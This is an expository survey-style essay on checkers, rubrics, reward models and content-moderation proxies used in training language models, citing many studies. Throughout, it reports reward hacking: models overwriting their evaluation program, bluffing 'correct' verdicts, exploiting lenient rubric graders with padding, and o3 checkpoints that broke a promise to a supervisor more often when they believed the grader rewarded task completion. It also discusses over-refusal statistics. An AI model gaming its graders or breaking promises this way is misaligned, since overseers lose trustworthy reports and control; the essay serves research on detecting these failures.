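Unit tests have a similar gap, since they can check a program on only a few inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. Yet models don't always exploit such gaps. Zhang trained a model on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs, and found that these faulty tests raised its training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems. The number of wrong programs accepted did not grow over 800 training steps. Each gap was probably specific to one problem, so the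 model could not learn a general way to exploit them.

A deliberate search can still find these gaps. On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for repairs to real software, Rajan's automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests in 18.4% of sampled tasks on the first attempt and 28.5% after repeated attempts. A stronger model could do the same search during training. Having a language model write better tests may not fix this, because 61.9% of the tests written this way rejected the correct repair.

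A math checker's settings can matter as much as its rules. In an audit by Xin, four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have handled. Two research teams that report using the same checker may therefore be training on very different rewards.

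Xin also found a setup that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A tolerance of 0.01% would have this effect, and it would look harmless to anyone thinking of decimals. An engineer who finds such a fault can fix it with one edit, but has little reason to look for it because the code appears correct.

Models also adapt when a checker wrongly rejects their answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English. Its mathematics was no worse, but the answers would have been useless to an English-speaking user.

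Formal proofs come closest to an exact check. In the programming language Lean, a small program verifies every step of a proof, but it can't verify that the formal statement matches the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

The most direct way for a model to exploit a checker is to change it. Wu and Tang trained models on coding problems in a setting where the model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. One model ended up overwriting the program in 99.9% of its attempts, while solving 1.2% of the problems. Developers can limit this by keeping the checker where the model can't access it. For agents that use software tools, such hardening cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success at the tasks.

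### When a checker can confirm only one verdict

A test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how this asymmetry affects a model that must say whether a program is correct. If the model calls the program buggy, it must give an input on which the program fails, and it receives a reward r if the checker confirms the failure. If it calls the program correct, it receives a reward b without any check.

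On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always pays b. Looking for a failing input pays r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding one. To a first approximation, training favors honesty when:

p × r / b > 1

One model found a valid failing input 73.5% of the time before training. With r = 1, the ratio is 1.47 if b is 0.5, so the rule favors honesty, and 0.82 if b is 0.9, so it favors bluffing. Across seven sets of conditions, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Some runs with a ratio below 1 recovered because the model got better at finding failures before bluffing took over. In a control, a lottery with the same average reward at the start determined the reward for an honest verdict, so getting better at finding failures did not increase it. Every control run with a ratio below 1 collapsed.

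The reward for honesty can also be too high. At a ratio of 3, the two models trained on code called about half of the correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high ratio and lowering it after the model's success rate rises. People set b and r and can read both, but the safe values depend on p, which they have to measure and which changes during training.

### Models that learn to aim at the grader

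In the experiments so far, training taught models particular tricks. It may also teach a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing that. During training, a model that does this can look identical to one that does what its developers want, because the grader usually rewards the same behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described graders that reward one coding style and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared their styles:

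grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when the users prefer it

The gap would be negative for a model that follows users and positive for one that follows the grader. Using two opposed preferences matters because, if the documents described only the grader's preference, a model trying to help users might treat it as the users' preference too.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from one run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead set users against leadership, the gap changed comparatively little during training, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

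They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then faced a coding task that it could finish only by using the tool. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
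|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looks more honest than the early one when the model believes the grader rewards honesty. A developer who tested the model only under that belief would conclude that training had made it more honest.

Two checks support the method. The researchers trained three versions of another model to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified each version's target. The grader gap was 86 points for a model that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to hack its rewards, and 33 for the original model. But the method has limits. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty in general. The figures also describe unfinished models, not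 the o3 that OpenAI released.

The effect may not be general. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear when they tried the experiment, during a training course, on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. This one person's replication shows that training with checkable rewards doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it used a different model, so it doesn't undermine the o3 result.

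Researchers have begun to study why a trait spreads in training when the reward doesn't directly measure it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the model reasons about its grader in 20% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, or 15% overall. If a round of training makes correct answers 1.2 times as common and wrong ones 0.8 times as common, the model will reason about its grader in 16% of its answers. The trait spreads because it is more common in correct answers, even if it did nothing to produce them. A trait that appears in no answers can't spread this way, even if it would increase the reward.

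Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separately measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training setups. Developers could use these measurements to find the pressure behind an unwanted trait and change that pressure, instead of only penalizing the trait when it appears.

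One possible explanation is variety in the training tasks. Working out what each grader rewards can help on every task, whereas a trick that exploits one checker is useless against the next. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate, even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. This prediction is still a hypothesis, and comparing o3 with Olmo 3 can't test it because the two models differ in too many other ways.

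## Written rubrics applied by a model

A checker needs a known answer, and many questions don't have one. For example, two doctors may agree on what good advice should cover but word it differently. For such questions, developers can combine a readable proxy with a learned one. People or a model write criteria in plain language, a language model (the grader) decides whether an answer meets them, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that model graders without a rubric usually rely on unstated criteria. A rubric states the criteria, but the grader that applies them is still a neural network.

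### Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. The assistant first criticized and revised its own answers according to these principles, and was then trained on the revisions. Next, it wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, and another language model picked the better one according to a randomly chosen principle.

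The researchers argued that this was more transparent than human feedback because anyone can read 16 principles, while tens of thousands of labels are too many to summarize. However, the principles shaped the reward only indirectly, through an ordinary opaque reward model trained on the model's choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Too much training against this reward model made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to tell people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

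In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI put the grader's verdicts straight into the reward. They thought that general principles left the grader too much discretion, so they broke a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". The grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a formula adds the results to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

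total reward = reward model score + sum of (weight × probability that the statement is true)

The formula has about 20 weights for each type of response, such as refusing or complying, and a few of them apply to combinations of statements. A laptop can fit the weights in minutes to examples ranked according to the policy. The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for one with forbidden content. People can read both kinds of weights, and on a measure that combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, the hand-set weights scored about 93 and the fitted weights 94.1.

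People who did not know which model had written each answer then compared three training methods:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness feedback only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The evaluators were researchers on the team. The model trained on human labels was also a second attempt. The first model refused every harmless request in the test because the labeled examples contained too few bad refusals, and the researchers discovered this only after training. The rules directly lower the reward for an unnecessary refusal.

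Using the same rules, the smallest grader judged 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%. Models trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI has used the method since the launch of GPT-4. Mu and colleagues expect it to work less well for tasks like essay writing, where explicit rules for quality are hard to state.

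### A separate rubric for each question

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers and put each criterion in a category. The researchers set the weights by category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. The reward is:

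reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too quickly can cause complications. The table applies three of the seven criteria to an invented answer. That answer recommends 150 mEq and calls the acidosis severe, but it doesn't explain why the dose is so much lower than 780 mEq.

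| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Says that the patient's base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| **Total** | 2.0 | | 1.3 |

The reward is 1.3 ÷ 2.0 = 0.65. A lenient grader might infer the missing explanation from the cautious dose and credit the second criterion, which would raise the reward to 1. Adding a false claim about side effects to the answer would not change the reward, because none of these criteria covers side effects.

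Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a grader that rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric method improved the trained model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, written by physicians, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more independent evidence that rubrics help. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well.

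The best method was somewhat harder to interpret because the grader received the whole rubric and returned one overall rating, which didn't show how much each criterion had counted. The researchers found the weighted sum easier to interpret but more brittle. The weights may matter less than the criteria. In a separate test, removing the category labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

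Models given a reference answer could write the criteria about as well as physicians. Training on the models' rubrics gave a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for the physicians' rubrics and 32.0% for rubrics a model wrote without reference answers.

Developers can also use rubrics alongside checkers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

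### Criteria the grader credits by mistake

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, once with a weak grader and once with a strong one in each of two fields, medicine and science. A panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers by the same rubrics. They did not use the panel in training, so any gap between its scores and the training reward came from the training grader.

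The researchers compared copies of the model saved every 25 training steps. They looked only at criteria that the grader credited in one copy but had not credited in the copy before it:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

For example, if the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects some of them, with a combined weight of 13, the rate is 65%.

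| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

In medicine, with the weak grader, the panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. The model's HealthBench score also peaked partway through training. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in the exploitation rate, so the problem was not limited to small models.

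The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. But on a measure of agreement with medical experts, the strong grader scored 80.2 and the panel models scored 79.7 to 80.9, so some of the strong grader's apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts. The evidence of exploitation is stronger for the weak grader, because it scored lower (76.3) and the HealthBench results point to the same problem.

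The researchers had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrongly given credits and sorted the explanations into three kinds. The examples below illustrate these kinds with the bicarbonate question.

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the grader accepts only some of them. An answer might give the dose without the four-hour period.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The grader infers something that the answer never says, such as the reason for a cautious dose.
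- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The grader accepts a related idea or a mention of the topic. It might credit any remark about acidosis as a statement that the acidosis is severe.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Because people can read the criteria, they could try rewriting them to prevent some errors, for example by splitting the dose and the period into two criteria. The study did not test this.

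Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper warning sign. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak grader's reward did not indicate that the peak had passed.

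*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that gives a grader known biases so that researchers can observe how a model begins to exploit them. The paper lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the common exploits.

### Faults the rubric leaves out

Accurate grading would not be enough if the rubric omitted something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

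| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain the difference. Criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the total weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 8.6%. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims.

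Even without the rubric, the panel compared answers under written instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller gap, and no doctors compared the answers. The evidence for the explanation based on the weights is also correlational, since the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. But when they repeated the analysis on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight is for avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

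The same training run raised the model's HealthBench score from 21% to 32%. A model can therefore score higher on a rubric-based test while giving answers that the panel considers worse, which is a reason for caution about the 31% gain that Gunjal and colleagues reported.

Researchers have proposed several changes to the method. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model being trained can't rely on a fixed template. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check criteria where possible and, for each remaining criterion, shows the grader only the material it needs. This should reduce grading errors, but neither method can add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

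Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics that included "pitfall" criteria, which describe faults, and found that removing these criteria made no difference to the score. They suggest that predicting a model's most harmful mistakes often takes human expertise. Mahmoud and colleagues propose updating rubrics during training, when new faults become visible.

### What people can read and what they have to test

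A written rubric makes omissions easier to find. Before any training, anyone can sort the criteria, add up the weights, and discover that nine-tenths of the reward is for including things. Nobody could check the labels behind an ordinary reward model this way.

The number of criteria makes this harder. The medical rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* contain about 155,000 criteria, compared with 16 principles in Constitutional AI. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 430 hours. An auditor would have to read a sample or have a model sort them, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with 12,956 criteria.

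Reading the rubric also doesn't show what the grader will accept. A strict grader and a lenient one can score the same answer differently on the criterion "explains why the first dose is only a partial correction". *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that changing the grader changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. Rubrics seem to help weaker graders. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models with graders of various sizes, the results ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and 0.220 to 0.254 without them.

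Graders can write a reason for each verdict, but the reasons may be unreliable. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the revised answers were generally less harmful.

Auditors must therefore test the grader on answers people have labeled, as OpenAI's researchers did with 518 answers. One test before training is not enough, because a grader's early accuracy may not last. The weak medical grader agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria when judging the original model's answers, but by the end of training the panel unanimously rejected 65% of the grader's new credits, measured by weight.

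### Reward models with named scores

Developers can also make the reward model more readable. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one that gives each answer 19 named scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network weights the scores according to the question, so that safety can matter more for a dangerous request than for a math problem. If length accounted for 60% of an answer's total, a developer could see that and correct it.

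Most of the named scores turned out to rise with length. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one:

adjusted score = named score − λ × verbosity score

For each score, they chose the λ that removed that score's correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correlation could still return on other answers.

The readable model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from. It did slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4) and much better on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). It also had more training data, so the named scores may not be the reason for the improvement. RewardBench uses only stored answers, so it doesn't test what happens when a model is trained against the scores.

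A score's name can also be misleading. *RM-Bench* (2024) examined the correctness and verbosity scores of a much larger reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. On math and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Developers name a score after what they mean it to measure, and only testing can show whether it does. The network that combines the scores is opaque too, since one can see its weights for any one question but not why it produced them.

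### Reward code written by language models

A language model can also write the reward as an ordinary program, which people can read in full and which needs no grader. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's code. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward programs, and the researchers trained a simulated robot with each one that ran. They gave GPT-4 the best program and a record of how each part of its reward had changed during training, and asked it to improve the program. Each search had five rounds of writing and training.

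One program, for a robot hand that turns an object, ended with this formula:

reward = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × speed penalty

The code sets the penalty to e^(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) when the object spins faster than 0.5, and to zero otherwise. The penalty therefore shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 to 0.007 at 1.5, which is the opposite of what its name suggests. A reader can discover this with a calculator, whereas finding the fault in Nemotron's correctness score required testing it on many answers.

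The reward programs that GPT-4 wrote for Eureka did better than expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalized scale. This shows that GPT-4 could write good reward code, but people can read both kinds of program, so the comparison doesn't show whether readable rewards match learned ones.

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) compared readable reward code with direct feedback from a smaller, open model. The code performed about as well only when a leading closed model wrote it with the help of expert demonstrations or specialist knowledge. Eureka also needs a reliable measure of success to choose among its candidate reward functions, which a robot simulator can provide but an open-ended conversation usually can't.

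## Word lists, classifiers and written policies in content moderation

Content moderators use much the same proxies as developers who train language models: fixed rules, learned classifiers, and language models that apply written criteria. Moderators aim to remove whatever breaks a community's rules and leave the rest. When they remove a comment, its author may want to know why and how to object.

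Suppose a forum bans personal insults and receives three comments:

- an insult: "You are an idiot."
- a harmless comment about lost keys: "I felt like an idiot when I found my keys in the door."
- a misspelled insult: "You are an id1ot."

| Mechanism | Insult | Lost keys | Misspelled insult | Reason the author could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule for "idiot" | Removes | Removes | Keeps | The word that matched |
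| Matching against known material | Keeps, unless this text is on the list | Keeps | Keeps | A match with a listed item |
| Learned toxicity classifier | Removes | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the threshold | A score |
| Language model with a written policy | Removes | Keeps | Removes | A rule and a written explanation |

The results in the last two rows are typical, but they vary between models. As in work on spam, a false positive here is a harmless comment that the system flags.

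### Keyword rules on Reddit

Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities and write their own rules. One of them, Chad Birch, developed AutoModerator in 2013 to apply such rules automatically, and Reddit built it into the site in 2015. Song, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ModSandbox*, describe how it works. Each rule contains one or more checks and an action. A check can look for words in a title or comment, or test the comment's length, the age of the account or the number of user reports. The action follows only if every check succeeds, as in this example:

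if the comment contains "idiot" and the account is less than 30 days old, hold the comment for review

Moderators can also write exceptions. Exempting comments that contain "I felt like" would allow the comment about lost keys, but also "I felt like telling you that you are an idiot."

A single pattern can cover several spellings. For example, `id[i1!]+ot` matches "idiot", "id1ot" and "idiiot", but not "idi0t" or "i d i o t". Discord, a chat service with a similar tool, recommends patterns to moderators who would otherwise have to list 50 variations of "free Nitro", a common scam phrase.

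AutoModerator removed about 103.6 million posts and comments in 2021, or 58.9% of everything Reddit's moderators removed. Reddit has since reported that automated systems, including AutoModerator and newer apps, handled 68.6% of moderators' removals in one reporting period. Many removals have nothing to do with abuse. For example, a community may require a tag in every title. A written check for the tag measures almost exactly what the moderators want, while a list of insulting words is a much weaker proxy for insults.

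For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators. MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019), reports that Automoderator saves moderators time and may protect their mental health, but that they still have to correct its mistakes. According to Venkatagiri's summary, *The Case of Reddit Automoderator* (2020), the study found a need for tools to audit Automoderator's rules and a place to share them.

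Moderators have to keep adding new misspellings and abbreviations to a filter as people find ways around it. Users can report the comments it misses (false negatives), which puts them in the moderators' review queue. False positives are harder to notice. Moderators discover that AutoModerator has wrongly removed a comment only if its author complains or someone reads the log, and one moderator told Song and colleagues that they seldom read it. Reddit had no official appeal process for AutoModerator's removals, so users had to write to the moderators.

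Moderators also had no way to preview a rule. Two of the five interviewed by Song and colleagues tested their rules by posting from spare accounts. The researchers built a tool that runs a draft rule on a community's existing posts, then uses a learned model to rank the posts by how likely the rule is to have misclassified them. This learned proxy helps moderators check a hand-built one but doesn't remove posts itself. In a trial with 20 moderators, those who used the tool wrote more sophisticated rules than those with a basic version.

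### Matching known material

A platform can also compare each upload with a list of items that people have already judged. A program reduces each item to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares the fingerprints. With an ordinary hash, changing one character changes the whole fingerprint, so a system with "You are an idiot." on its list would miss "You are an idiot!"

For images, platforms use hashes that change only slightly when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. In an invented example, each hash has 64 bits, and the system treats two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in at most 8. A resized copy might differ from the original in 3 bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. Raising the limit catches more altered copies but produces more false matches.

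Hash matching suits material that is unacceptable wherever it appears, such as intimate images shared without consent. StopNCII, a service from the British nonprofit SWGfL, lets people create a hash of such an image on their own device without sending the image to anyone. Reddit credits StopNCII with an 89.6% increase over the previous period in the chat messages Reddit removed for this violation. The increase reflects more matches but doesn't measure how many were correct.

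An auditor can read the comparison rule and confirm that two fingerprints are close. But a fingerprint alone doesn't show whether the original image belonged on the list, so an author who disputes a match needs a person to look at the image.

### Perspective and the tests that exposed its faults

A learned classifier can flag content without being given the exact word or item in advance. Perspective, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017, scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times used it to moderate comments.

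Suppose a classifier gives the plain insult a score of 0.95, the lost-keys comment 0.70 and the misspelled insult 0.40. A threshold of 0.8 catches only the plain insult. A threshold of 0.35 catches both insults but also removes the harmless comment. No threshold classifies all three correctly. If the lost-keys comment were removed, its author would learn only that it scored 0.70.

Even the meaning of a score is unclear, because it depends on how common toxic comments are. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, point out that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose 90% of the comments that score 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic. On a site where only 2.7% of comments are toxic, about 20% of the comments with that score would be toxic, because harmless comments are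 so much more common.

Researchers found most of Perspective's faults by testing it. Soon after the launch, Hosseini and colleagues showed that misspelling an insult, or putting a full stop inside it, could sharply lower its score. Jigsaw found in its own early tests that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and published the result. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) tested insults with "not" in front of them. Perspective classified only 0.3% of one test set correctly, but the researchers appear to have built that set around Perspective's scores, so the figure doesn't show how often it makes this mistake in ordinary use.

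In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. Labelers were less likely to call these tweets offensive when told the dialect, so some of the bias probably came from the labels. Jigsaw's Perspective classifier also flagged this dialect too often. Jigsaw had not documented who labeled its data or how, so outsiders who measured the disparity couldn't trace its cause.

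An overall accuracy figure can easily hide such faults when they affect few of the test comments. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, groups short test sentences by the kind of case they test, such as misspelled slurs, slurs that a group uses about itself, and hateful statements quoted in order to condemn them. A developer can then see which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong, but not why.

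Testing can't find a fault that nobody thinks to look for. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention, so an insult after that point had no effect on the score. Jigsaw also trained it on labels that didn't fit the published definition. Under that definition, a toxic comment had to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion, but labelers could call a comment toxic for either reason.

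Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had changed the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Retraining may have improved the classifier, since slurs and coded language change, but users couldn't tell whether a change in their results came from the comments or from the classifier.

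Developers of language models used Perspective to filter training text and then to grade the models' answers. If Perspective wrongly flagged text in a dialect, the filter removed examples of that dialect, and Perspective's grades couldn't show that the model had lost anything useful because they had the same bias.

Perspective is available until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study the classifier. They warn that OpenAI's free moderation service could create a similar dependence, because OpenAI can change the model without changing its name.

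### Language models that read the policy

Moderators using a policy-reading model write down what they want, much as developers write a rubric for a model grader. The forum's policy might read: "Remove comments that insult another person. Keep comments in which people criticize themselves." The model reads the policy and the comment, then gives a label and, if asked, a reason. Moderators can change the policy without retraining the model. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that an update takes hours instead of weeks.

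OpenAI released two such models, both called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It tested them by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 and 32.5% for the model it was adapted from. These scores look low partly because the test is strict. A model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

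OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In its announcement, OpenAI recommends the policy-reading models for platforms that lack enough examples to train a classifier, or that care more about explanations than speed.

*BELLS-O* (2026) compared safety systems on 100 harmful chatbot exchanges in each of 11 categories. Averaged over the categories, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model detected 89%. Qwen3Guard, a model trained specifically for this task, detected 95% on its strict setting, and OpenAI's moderation service detected 74%. These figures measure only recall, and a strict setting can raise recall while also flagging more harmless exchanges.

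Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared general-purpose models with the system that the social network Bluesky actually uses. In that system, a commercial AI service applies six labels, such as graphic violence, and human moderators apply three, such as threats. The researchers labeled 4,000 posts themselves under Bluesky's policy, including 1,000 random posts, of which they judged 2.7% harmful. They then gave each model the policy and compared results by F1, which combines precision and recall:

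F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table converts their precision and recall into approximate results for 1,000 posts, 27 of them harmful.

| System | Harmful posts found | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4, an open model | 18 | 25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 35 | 0.41 |

Gemini found about six times as many harmful posts as Bluesky's system did, but it flagged almost one harmless post for each harmful one it found. That may be acceptable if people review every flag. Automatic removal would wrongly take down about 15,000 of every million posts. The sample contained so few harmful posts that the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

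Training a model for safety didn't always help. On the same random posts, a version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, had an F1 of 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not raise its score to the general model's level. Yet in *Case as Judge* (2026), which used a different dataset, Llama Guard had a precision of 82% and a recall of 84% on hateful content. A trained classifier may therefore do well on the categories it learned but badly on another platform's rules.

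*Case as Judge* proposes a system that decides a new case by a vote among 16 similar past cases. On hateful content it reached 88% precision and 90% recall, compared with 81% and 85% for a fine-tuned model. An operator could also show the content's author the cases that decided the vote. Majumdar and colleagues, however, found that giving Gemini past decisions instead of written instructions produced nearly the same F1 but took about three times as much time and money.

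### Consistency, reasons and cost

Majumdar and colleagues gave the models shorter and longer versions of Bluesky's policy. Between 95% and 96% of decisions stayed the same, but adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged. Harmful posts are rare, so a few changed decisions can make a large difference to the number of flags. Some of that change was desirable, since the longer versions contained exceptions that the shorter ones left out. The test therefore can't show how much decisions would change if a policy were reworded without changing its meaning.

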